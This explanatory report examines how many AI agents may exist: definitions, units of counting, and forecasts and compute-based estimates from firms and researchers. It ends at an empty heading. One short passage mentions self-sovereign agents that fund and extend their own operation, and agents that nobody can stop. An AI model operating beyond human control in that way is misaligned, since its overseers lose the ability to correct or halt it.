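# How many AI agents there may be: personal assistants, independent agents and the consequences of their numbers

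## What counts as an AI agent, and whose agent it is

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. Since about 2023, companies have been building agents on top of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers have begun to ask what happens when large numbers of agents act at once.

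In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that it "will likely be possible for large fractions of all humans" to have a personal AI assistant in the near future. They also expect even larger numbers of agents to operate independently of individual people. Their claim about assistants is more cautious than their claim about independent agents, because billions of people could be able to have an assistant and never use one. They give no figure, date or method for either claim.

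The passage is about risk. Researchers designed the older methods of coordinating software agents for small groups, or assumed that somebody could train every agent and inspect its internal state. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that such methods will govern a "complex (and simply huge!)" web of interactions in which different people and organisations control different agents and nobody sees the whole. Most of the paper is about remedies, chiefly markets in which agents bid for resources and which are partly separated from the human economy.

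So the numbers are a premise, and the argument could hold even if they turned out several times too high. It depends just as much on who controls the agents. If one company ran a million agents on one model, the population would be huge, but the company could retrain them all and read all their logs, so the old assumptions would partly hold.

### How an agent runs

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. In an example from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a model given the words "Someone opened the" assigns "door" a higher probability than "chair". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Running a finished model this way is called inference. Training is the earlier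 process that sets the model's internal numbers.

To turn that loop into something that can book a restaurant table, developers wrap the model in ordinary software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools, carries out the model's tool requests, and feeds the results back in as new text. In Gabriel and colleagues' restaurant example, the assistant asks the user about cuisine, place and time, and checks the user's calendar for clashes. It then searches the web, shows the user some options, and fills in and submits the restaurant's booking form. Each step takes at least one more round of inference, and the model uses tokens to read the calendar as well as to write to the user.

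An instance is one running copy of a model with its own task and memory. "Copy" is a loose word, because a data centre can serve many instances from the same stored model. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Two instances of the same model differ in the text each works from, meaning its instructions, history and results so far. We therefore can't count instances by counting chips or model files.

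The Model Context Protocol is a technical standard that lets an agent connect to outside tools and data sources through one common interface. Another standard, Agent2Agent, lets agents from different makers find one another, pass each other tasks and return results.

### How strict the definition is

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. By that definition, the world was full of agents long before language models, so a forecast of large numbers is uninformative. A 2023 definition on the same list requires actions that contribute to goals over an extended period, without anybody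 having specified the behaviour in advance, which excludes thermostats.

Recent glossaries stay close to the narrower idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment in pursuit of goals, "with little to no human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses almost the same wording. Both give delegating tasks to other agents as an example of what an agent does.

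The phrase about oversight makes agents harder to count. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that an assistant check with its user before doing anything the user might not expect, and an assistant that does so gets a fair amount of oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, uses a more workable criterion, under which a system must be able to do most tasks independently but may depend on a person for critical decisions. A coding agent that stops for approval before every risky change meets this criterion but arguably fails the glossary definitions. A count of the assistants people really use has to include such systems.

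### Principals and personal assistants

A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that can instruct or stop it. The term comes from law and economics, where a client is an attorney's principal and shareholders are the principals of a company's directors.

An agent's principal can be someone other than the person typing to it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes between the developer, who helps to build a system, the deployer, who operates it and serves it to others, and the user, who gives it instructions. A passenger who types a complaint to an airline's customer-service agent is the user, but the agent acts for the airline, because the airline decides what refunds it may offer and can switch it off.

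A personal AI assistant is an agent that acts for one particular person and keeps that person's preferences and permissions. Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from Gabriel and colleagues' 2024 work on the ethics of assistants. The two papers share several authors, so the definitions in the older one are the best guide to what the newer one means. Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. Under this definition, a faulty assistant, such as one that books the wrong restaurant, still counts as an assistant. They call an assistant personal if it serves a unique individual, semi-personal if it serves a small group such as a family, and impersonal if it serves whoever meets some condition, such as any customer who wants advice.

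The airline's agent is impersonal in this sense. Gabriel and colleagues would still call it an assistant, but it acts for no particular person, so it doesn't belong with the personal assistants when they are compared with all other agents. A family's shared assistant is a borderline case that seems to fit best with the personal ones.

### What "independent" covers

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, "operating independently of individual humans" could mean that no single person owns the agent, or that no human controls it. The rest of the paper supports the first, wider reading. In one scenario, agents do science for research organisations. In another, two personal assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation through a third agent, which presumably acts for a hotel or booking site. An independent agent, then, is any agent that does not act for one particular person, which covers three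 quite different situations.

Organisations run many agents of their own to answer customers, check invoices or watch computer networks. The organisation is the principal of these agents and can instruct them and switch them off, so they are independent only of individual people.

Sub-agents are instances that another agent starts to do part of its task. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents delegate, describes a main agent that can use three types of sub-agent: a planner and an explorer, which can only read files, and a coder, which can also change them. A second version keeps the planner but splits the explorer into five specialists and the coder into two, which makes eight types. If the main agent called on each type once, the same job would involve four agents in the first version and nine in the second, only because an engineer designed the system differently.

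There are decent reasons to count a sub-agent as an agent rather than just a tool. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal agents, treats each sub-agent as an agent with its own standing instructions, role and working method, and a memory separate from that of the agent that started it. The main agent gives it work in ordinary language rather than the fixed format a conventional program would use, so a badly worded request can misdirect it. It is less clear whether sub-agents are *independent* agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that an agent may take its direction from another AI system, but when a personal assistant starts a sub-agent, the assistant is itself acting for a person.

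If sub-agents count as independent and the average assistant has more than one, then independent agents outnumber assistants, and the expectation of "even larger numbers" is met even if every agent acts within someone's instructions. Some systems use far more than one. Arbel and colleagues cite the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, whose developer advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for a complex task.

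The remaining agents have no principal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses that name for AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and describes them as a near-term possibility. An agent that somebody started but nobody can now stop also belongs in this group. *The Agent Economy* (2026) says that every action of today's agents still depends on a human who has the legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys. It makes this general claim in support of a proposal to remove that dependence, and a survey of running agents would be better evidence.

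### The unit decides the total

Arbel and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, illustrate the problem of counting agents with a story set in 2030. A man lets the Claude app on his phone speed up his internet connection, and the app makes seventeen copies of itself to do so. The problem is whether to count one agent or eighteen.

Their answer depends on what the count is for. "Thin" identity means tying each action to a human principal, so that a court can find the person responsible. The number of copies hardly matters for this purpose. "Thick" identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. Eighteen copies that share one goal might count as a single unit, but they would count as several if their goals conflicted. Nobody can do a thick count from a company's records, because these list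 sessions and accounts rather than goals, which are much harder to observe.

Other units are easier to count, but they give very different totals. Suppose a firm buys one agent product and gives accounts to 100 staff. Each person keeps 5 sessions open, which makes 500 sessions. The main agent in each session has started 4 sub-agents, so there are 5 instances per session and 2,500 in total. If each instance is active 5% of the time, an average of 125 are running at any moment.

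| Unit | The firm's total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | How many designs need testing, and how far could one fault spread? |
| Account | 100 | How many people have an assistant? |
| Session | 500 | How many pieces of work are open? |
| Instance in existence | 2,500 | How many agents would a complete register list? |
| Instance running now | 125 | How much computing capacity do the agents need, and how many can affect one another at this moment? |

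All five totals are correct, and a press release could describe any of them as the firm's "agents".

The 2,500 instances are a stock, the number of agents that exist on a given day. The firm also has a flow, the number of agents it starts per day. If staff leave their sessions open for months, the flow is close to zero. If they open five new sessions each morning and close them at night, the flow is 2,500 a day, or 625,000 over a year of 250 working days, though no more than 2,500 ever exist at once. The flow matters to anyone who has to issue an identity to each new agent or store its records, but it is a poor measure of how many agents are interacting at any one time.

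With new sessions every day, the flow also yields the average number running at once:

agents running at once = agents started per day × fraction of a day that each one runs

For the firm this gives an average of 2,500 × 0.05 = 125 instances running at once, where 5% of a day is 72 minutes. If all the activity falls within an eight-hour working day, about 375 run at once during those hours and none outside them. Someone planning computing capacity, or the staff to watch the agents, needs the higher figure.

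Human-equivalent workers measure AI output rather than the number of agents. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of output that people judge equal to one person's working day, on tasks that the AI can do. If the firm's managers estimate that a day's output from all its agents would have taken staff 320 hours, the agents amount to 40 human-equivalent workers at eight hours each. This is the unit for questions about jobs and wages. It can rise while the number of agents falls, since one instance of a better model may do the work that five instances did before.

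Comparing personal assistants with independent agents takes some care for the same reason. If the firm's 2,000 sub-agents count as independent, they outnumber its 100 accounts by twenty to one. If we compare instances with instances, they outnumber its 500 main agents by four to one. But if each sub-agent belongs to the member of staff whose session started it, the firm has no independent agents.

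## Published forecasts of how many agents there will be

Tomašev and colleagues do not estimate how many of either kind of agent there will be, but technology companies and the analysts who advise them have published many forecasts. The main worldwide totals range from about 1 billion agents in 2029 to 900 billion in 2035, excluding estimates based on chip supply, such as Barclays'. The forecasters disagree about how fast agents will spread, but much of the gap arises because they forecast for different years and count in different units.

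The figure of 900 billion agents comes from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. Announcing a report on the world in 2035, Huawei (2025) wrote that nine billion people "will become connected to 900 billion agents". It said that its researchers had held over 200 workshops in two years and talked to more than 100 experts, scholars, customers and partners, but it did not explain how they arrived at the figure. When Huawei published a follow-up in September 2026, Reuters described the earlier figure more cautiously, as the number of agents that "could be active".

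Gartner, a firm that sells research and advice about technology, has made two of the best-known forecasts. According to IT-Online's *These are Gartner’s top strategic predictions* (2026), Gartner expects more than 10 billion autonomous agents to "clog public services" by the end of 2030. It expects agents to find out what their users are entitled to and file the claims with hardly any human effort, so government offices will face a flood of applications. The forecast seems to cover only agents that deal with public services, not all the agents in the world.

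The other forecast is about large companies. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that the average "Global Fortune 500" enterprise, presumably one of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, gave the figure as "up to" 150,000 and reported that Gartner based it on several surveys and on usage data.

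The widely quoted forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 comes from IDC, a market research firm. Writers often credit it to Microsoft, which sponsored the May 2025 IDC document containing the figure and has used the forecast to promote software for managing agents. *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025), a blog post by the technology company Lantern Studios, correctly credits IDC.

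IDC has since published a lower number. *Agent Adoption* (IDC, 2025), from December, forecasts over 1 billion actively deployed agents in 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million in 2025 and, if growth is steady, about 400 million in 2028, less than a third of the earlier forecast. IDC may have changed its definition between the two forecasts. Perilli (2026) presented the newer number for IDC in April, in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, and Cyber Magazine (2026) used it in an August feature on Microsoft.

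Two chief executives have also made forecasts, both about their own companies' plans. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said in March 2026 that he hoped the company would have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents in ten years. During Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said it was extremely unlikely that billions of people would not have a personal agent in five years, "or whatever period of time you want", so five years was not a firm date. Meta had not yet released the agent he was describing.

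| Forecaster and date | Number | Target year | Unit | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, September 2025 | 900 billion | 2035 | Agents connected to people | Workshops and talks with experts |
| Gartner, September 2026, as reported by IT-Online | Over 10 billion | End of 2030 | Autonomous agents that use public services | None reported |
| Gartner, April 2026 | Over 150,000, up from under 15 in 2025 | 2028 | Agents in use at one very large company | Surveys and usage data, according to Infocom |
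| IDC, May 2025, as reported by Lantern Studios | 1.3 billion | 2028 | Deployed agents | None reported |
| IDC, December 2025 | Over 1 billion | 2029 | Actively deployed agents | A model of adoption by type of agent |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, March 2026 | 7.5 million | About 2036 | Agents working with Nvidia's staff | None, a stated hope |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, July 2026 | "Billions" | About 2031 | People with a personal agent | None, his own judgement |

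### Agents per person

The forecasts imply very different numbers of agents per person, counting only the people each forecast covers. The world populations below are rounded United Nations projections, except for the nine billion, which is Huawei's own figure. The figure for large companies assumes that the companies on Fortune's Global 500 list will continue to employ about 70 million people in total.

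| Forecast | People | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2035 | 9 billion | 100 |
| Nvidia, about 2036 | 75,000 staff | 100 |
| Gartner's 10 billion, 2030 | 8.6 billion | 1.2 |
| Gartner, large companies, 2028 | 140,000 staff per company | 1.1 |
| IDC's older forecast, 2028 | 8.4 billion | 0.15 |
| IDC's newer forecast, 2029 | 8.5 billion | 0.12 |

Zuckerberg's forecast implies at least one agent for each person who has an assistant. If "billions" means at least two billion, that is about a quarter of humanity or more.

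Huawei and Nvidia both give a ratio of 100 agents to one person, but this is a coincidence. Huawei's figure covers nine billion people, including infants and people who have never been online, while Huang was talking about the staff of Nvidia, a very rich technology company that makes the chips agents run on. Every Nvidia engineer could have a hundred agents even if most people had none.

Much of the gap between IDC's and Huawei's forecasts comes from their different target years. IDC's fortyfold rise over four years is about 2.5 times a year. If agents kept multiplying at that rate after 2029, there would be about 250 billion of them in 2035. Huawei's total for 2035 is 900 times IDC's figure for 2029, but less than four times this extended figure. That doesn't make Huawei's number likely, because IDC's growth rate would multiply the number of agents by 10,000 in ten years, and chips, electricity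 and customers would all have to keep up.

The forecasts also depend on what counts as an agent. Huawei predicts that 90% of the 900 billion agents will run on mobile devices, according to a Huawei partner article in Total Telecom. That is 810 billion agents, or 90 for each person, so each device must hold many of them. Huawei also expects mobile apps to become "service nodes driven by AI agents". If every app counted as an agent, a phone with 90 apps would roughly match that figure. This is only a guess at how Huawei reached its number, but if it's right, 900 billion is easier to believe and much less dramatic, since most of these agents would be phone features that are idle most of the day.

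Other Huawei figures count connections rather than agents, and one agent can have many connections. RCR Wireless' *100 billion agents* reports an estimate that agent connections could reach 100 billion, without giving a date, while Computer Weekly reports "trillions of intelligent connections" by 2030. Gartner (2025) estimated that 3 billion internet-connected business machines could already act as customers, and expected 8 billion by 2030. An office printer that orders its own ink would fit that description, though few people would call it an AI agent.

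Gartner's forecast for large companies is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Fifteen agents at each of 500 companies makes 7,500 agents in 2025, while IDC's figures imply 25 million worldwide that year. The largest companies almost certainly had more than 0.03% of the world's agents, so Gartner probably used a much narrower definition for 2025, perhaps counting only agents that IT departments had formally approved.

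By 2028 the same 500 companies would have 75 million agents, 10,000 times as many. IDC expects agent use among the 2,000 largest public companies to grow only tenfold by 2027. The most likely explanation is that Gartner's later figure includes agents that employees build for themselves. Gartner warns about such agents, and an average of 150,000 agents per company is close to one per employee. If so, part of the 10,000-fold rise comes from a change in what counts as a company's agent.

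IDC gives more detail than the others, which makes its forecast easier to check. It expects its billion agents to perform 217 billion actions a day, or 217 each, which seems reasonable for software that works around the clock. But it puts their daily consumption at 3.7 trillion "Tokens/Calls", which Perilli's slides shorten to tokens. If all of these are tokens, each action uses 17, or about a dozen English words, which is too few for an agent to read the subject lines in an inbox. IDC may be mixing tokens with calls to other software, in which case nobody can use the figure to estimate how much computing capacity the agents need.

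### Salesforce's billion agents

Most of the target years are still ahead, but the deadline for one public goal has passed. In September 2024, Salesforce, a seller of software for managing customers, launched Agentforce, a product for building agents. It said it aimed to reach one billion agents by the end of 2025.

In December 2025 Salesforce said that it had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals since the launch and that customers were paying for over 9,500 of them. In February 2026 it reported 29,000 deals and 2.4 billion "agentic work units", its own count of tasks agents have completed.

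The two figures count deals and tasks, not agents. The average deal would have to cover about 34,000 agents for 29,000 deals to reach the goal of a billion. If each agent took 217 actions a day, as in IDC's forecast, and each task took one action, about 30,000 agents could complete 2.4 billion tasks in a year. If each task took ten actions, the work would need about 300,000 agents.

Salesforce almost certainly missed its goal if an agent is something a customer sets up and keeps. It might have met the goal if every new instance counts, because each customer conversation can start one and a large retailer has millions of conversations a year. The word "agents" could mean either, and Huawei's and Gartner's forecasts will have the same problem when they fall due.

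### Whether independent agents will outnumber assistants

One argument for expecting more independent agents than assistants is that the number of people limits the number of assistants. If everyone alive in 2030 had one, there would be about 8.6 billion, and there could be more only if people had several each. Organisations face no such limit, because once a company has built an agent, it can start another copy for little more than the cost of inference. IDC's figures imply that an average action will cost less than a tenth of a US cent in 2029.

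Companies also have reasons to run several agents per employee. Software makers are building agents into the programs that staff already use. Gartner (2025) expected 40% of business applications to include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. A company that uses a hundred such applications could acquire forty agents without deciding to build any. Gartner (2026) expects sales departments to have ten agents for every human seller by 2028.

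Assistants also create work for other agents. An assistant that plans a holiday might deal with an airline's agent, a hotel's and an insurer's. The same airline agent can serve a million assistants, so this doesn't imply three independent agents for every assistant. If we count products, a billion assistants could share a few million service agents. If we count instances, each conversation needs its own copy of the service agent, so independent agents outnumber assistants when the average assistant holds more than one conversation at a time.

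The two counts can differ widely for a single company. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations, uses one business agent on WhatsApp to take bookings, from choosing the car to payment. That is one agent by the first count, but as many agents as there are open conversations by the second. Meta told investors that over one month the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help.

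Meta's plans suggest that there will be more accounts for assistants than for independent agents. More than 1 million businesses use Meta's business agents each week, and Zuckerberg said that hundreds of millions of small businesses use its platforms. Even if every one of them had an agent, there would be far fewer business agents than the billions of personal agents he expects.

The number of independent agents could also stay down if one capable agent replaces many narrow ones. A firm might build separate agents for invoices, refunds and travel because its current model makes fewer mistakes with a narrow task and a short list of tools. With a more reliable model, a single agent could do all three jobs, and the firm would have only one set of permissions to manage. Gartner already advises companies to retire redundant agents, and Perilli advises them to shut down the wrong ones quickly.

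Disappointing results would also give companies a good reason to cut the number of agents they pay for. Gartner expects that fewer than 40% of sellers will say agents have improved productivity by the time agents outnumber sellers ten to one.

But consolidation reduces the number of products much more than the number of instances. If a firm replaces ten narrow agents with one general agent and its staff still hand over 2,500 tasks a day, the firm still starts at least 2,500 instances a day. The number running at once falls only if the general agent finishes sooner or does work itself that the old agents passed to sub-agents. The instances also become more alike, which raises the risk of correlated failure, where many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, data or instructions.

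None of the forecasts shows whether assistants or independent agents will be more numerous, because none of them divides all agents by whose they are. IDC's types are all business software, Zuckerberg was talking about people with assistants, and Gartner's 10 billion combines agents that people, companies and governments create. Comparing the forecasts doesn't help much either, because at IDC's growth rate there would be about 6 billion business agents in 2031, when Zuckerberg expects "billions" of personal ones, so either group could be larger. On the arguments alone, independent agents will probably outnumber assistants if we count instances and include sub-agents, but if we count accounts, either could be more numerous.

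Even if independent agents outnumber assistants, most independent agents may have human supervisors. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as goal-driven tools that need no human oversight. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the share may well be higher now. But Infocom reported that Max Goss, the analyst who presented Gartner's forecast of 150,000 agents per company, expects people to stay involved over the next two years, mainly because of security and governance.

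### What the forecasters sell

Every forecaster in the table stands to gain if people expect a great many agents. Huawei's partner article in Total Telecom goes on from the forecast of 900 billion agents to the upgraded radio hardware that mobile networks would need. In a press release about the "agentic internet", Huawei told network operators that better-managed networks would make customers more willing to pay for premium services. Huawei's *Exploring the Intelligent World* puts its forecast that agents will generate over 90% of traffic on the same page as a forecast that world investment in digital infrastructure will exceed $11 trillion by 2035.

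Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on. Zuckerberg was speaking to investors and needed to explain Meta's spending. That day, Meta said it would spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, and The Next Web reported that Meta's shares fell 10%.

Gartner and IDC, by contrast, sell advice and have a reputation for accuracy to protect. Gartner also publishes discouraging predictions, such as the one about sales staff. But clients pay for advice when they expect a large change, welcome or not. Gartner published its forecast of 150,000 agents per company in an announcement about the risks of having too many, where it also directed clients to its guidance on managing them. IDC followed its forecast with a list of things technology providers should do now.

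Forecasts from people with a commercial interest can still be right, and some of these forecasters can help make theirs come true. Huang has a large say in how many agents Nvidia runs. Once Meta has a personal agent that works, it can offer it to the 3.6 billion people who use its apps every day. The two companies' forecasts are decent evidence of what they intend to supply, but weaker evidence of what people will use. Zuckerberg said that today's early personal agents take "a bunch of fiddling" to set up and may stop working well over time.

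Microsoft, Lantern Studios and Cyber Magazine have all quoted IDC, so their repetition of its figures adds no evidence that the figures are right. The forecasts are good evidence that large companies are preparing for many more agents than they have now, but poor evidence for any particular total, because the forecasters don't publish uncertainty ranges or enough of their working for anyone else to repeat the calculation.

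Gartner's forecast for large companies should be the easiest to check, because it names a year and a group of companies. But checking it requires counting the agents, and most companies are not ready to do that. Gartner is still advising them to build a central inventory, and only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents.

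## Estimates from computing capacity

Researchers can estimate how many agents the world could run without asking any company for an inventory. The calculation is a single division:

number of agents = available computing capacity ÷ capacity that each agent uses

This estimate is an upper limit on how many agents can work at once, not a forecast, because companies also need chips for training and may not find customers for every agent they could run. More agents than that can exist, since an agent waiting for instructions needs hardly any computing. If a forecast implies more work than the chips can do, either the forecast is wrong or most of its agents are idle.

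Both numbers in the division are hard to estimate. AI companies rarely publish how many chips they have, and one agent may write a few sentences a day while another runs continuously.

### Copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did an early version of this calculation in 2023. He asked how many copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, the company could run on the chips that had trained it. He measured capacity in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies that the chips together performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

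To produce one token, a model performs roughly two operations for each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Davidson assumed 500 billion parameters, which makes 10¹² operations per token. He then counted every ten tokens a second as one copy working at human speed, a generous allowance for everything a person thinks, says and writes. That gives:

3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² ÷ 10 = 300,000 copies of GPT-4

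For later models, he assumed ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data at each step. Training would then take 100 times as much computing, but generating each token would take only ten times as much, so the number of copies would rise tenfold each time, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

### OpenAI's digital workers

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) did a fuller calculation for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on GPT-5, counting only tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

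They began with press reports about OpenAI's chips. Computing capacity is often measured in H100 equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. They estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. They also estimated that chips doing inference reach 5% to 30% of their top speed, so this capacity yields about 10²⁵ operations a day. They thought GPT-5 needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

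Denain and colleagues also estimated GPT-5's daily output from usage. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, and customers who connect their own software to the model used a quarter as many tokens as ChatGPT did, GPT-5 was producing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. They found it reassuring that Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day at the time, but this is a weak check because Google's figure probably includes input as well as output.

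People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so at that rate 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 80 million people. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth much less than a token of human thought. Denain and colleagues therefore also used tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour.

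| Basis | Tokens for one day's work | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the estimate rules out very little except a tiny workforce or one of several billion.

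Epoch AI's article compares its estimate of 7 million workers with the result of an older method, which divides computing capacity by the capacity of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips could run about 100,000 brains. The article calls this "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. The subtitle also mentions "tens of millions" of workers, so both phrases may be left over from a draft in which the estimate was nearer 50 million. The comparison also assumes that the brains run 24 hours a day while the workers work eight. If both are counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and Epoch AI's estimate is 20 times larger.

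Davidson's forecast of 3 million copies of GPT-5 turned out too low. Counting each copy as ten tokens a second, as he did, 19 trillion tokens a day would support about 22 million copies. One reason for the gap is that he expected GPT-5 to use 10¹³ operations per token, at least 16 times Epoch AI's estimate.

### How the assumptions move the result

Estimates for 2030 depend heavily on the number of operations per token. Epoch AI has projected that a company could by 2030 train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If training lasted 100 days, the company would own chips that perform about 2.3 × 10²² operations a second, nearly 8,000 times as many as in Davidson's calculation. The next table shows how many copies those chips could run at ten tokens a second under three assumptions about the number of operations per token.

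| How the cost of a token changes | Operations per token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to training, at GPT-3's ratio | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| With the square root of training, as Davidson assumed | 8 × 10¹³ | 28 million |
| No change since GPT-4 | 10¹² | 2.3 billion |

The lowest result comes from assuming that doubling a model's training always doubles the cost of running it. Nobody has given a good reason to expect that, and developers have strong reasons to prevent it. The square-root rule follows if developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that costs would stay roughly flat because developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less computing. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-5 fit his view better.

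The estimates also depend on the speed that counts as one worker. Aschenbrenner put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate, which would raise the highest result to about 14 billion workers. The rate from the METR tasks is much higher, at eight million tokens in an eight-hour day, or 278 a second. If every worker needed that many, the same chips would support only about 80 million.

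So reasonable estimates of the agent population could differ by a factor of more than 100 for the same number of chips, even without the least plausible assumption. Better data on chips wouldn't settle this, because most of the disagreement is about how many tokens it takes to match one worker's output.

### Why memory matters

These estimates measure computing capacity by how much arithmetic chips can do. Agents also need a lot of memory, because at each step they work from a long history of instructions, files and earlier results. The chip stores a processed version of that history, called a cache, so that the model doesn't have to process it all again. Denain and colleagues acknowledged that a better estimate might account for how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, as the forecasting group AI Futures had tried to do in its *AI 2027* report.

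Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell family, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. At the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of these chips made up some 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

A chip first reads all of a request's input at once, at a rate limited by how fast it does arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token it has to fetch the model's parameters and the session's cache from memory, so memory speed limits this stage. Operators get more output from each chip by serving many sessions together, because the sessions can share each fetch of the parameters. But each session needs its own cache, and longer inputs take more arithmetic to read. In a rack of 72 GB200 chips, total output stops rising at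 about 870 sessions if each starts with 8,000 tokens of text, and at about 130 if each starts with 25,000.

Epoch AI adjusted this theoretical model to match 111 test runs on real hardware. The right-hand column below shows the adjusted model's results divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

| Text at the start of each request | Output per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips | Sessions writing at once |
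|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

The length of the history alone changes the estimate by a factor of 40. Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input, so the middle row is the best guide to what existing agents need. Agents that work for days and remember everything would be closer to the bottom row.

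### What the chips made by 2027 could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, extended this approach to future chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye therefore used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300 chips, or their equivalent, could be made, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

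They found that with today's most capable models, these agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee, so this work would take about 33 million to 170 million agents. With the cheaper Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this figure of nearly 2 billion agents the upper bound.

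An agent's working hours don't measure how much work it gets done. An agent may write code much faster than an engineer but then spend hours on a mistake that the engineer would have noticed in a minute. Li and Bye say that agents are faster but that the quality of their work varies. So Li and Bye's figures can't be compared directly with the 7 million digital workers in the OpenAI estimate, which was meant to account for the tokens that a day's work takes.

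The estimate also covers all the chips made in those three years, and companies will use many of them for training or install them late. If a fifth of the capacity ran agents, the totals would be 7 million to 33 million on the best models, or about 380 million on the cheaper model.

The bank Barclays gave a higher range, with less explanation. According to *Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?*, it estimated that the industry could support between 1.5 billion and 22 billion agents "next year", which probably means 2026, since the models it mentions date the estimate to about 2025. The low figure is for expensive models such as OpenAI's o1, and the high one is for cheaper models such as DeepSeek R1. Barclays thought that most products would use cheaper models, and that switching to them could let the industry serve 15 times as many users. The top of its range is also about 15 times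 the bottom, so the choice of model may explain the whole difference.

Barclays' estimate of 22 billion agents is more than ten times Li and Bye's upper bound, although Li and Bye counted chips from a later period. The most likely explanation is that Barclays assumed each agent would work for only part of the day. If each agent worked an hour or two a day, that would account for the difference.

### Shortage or glut

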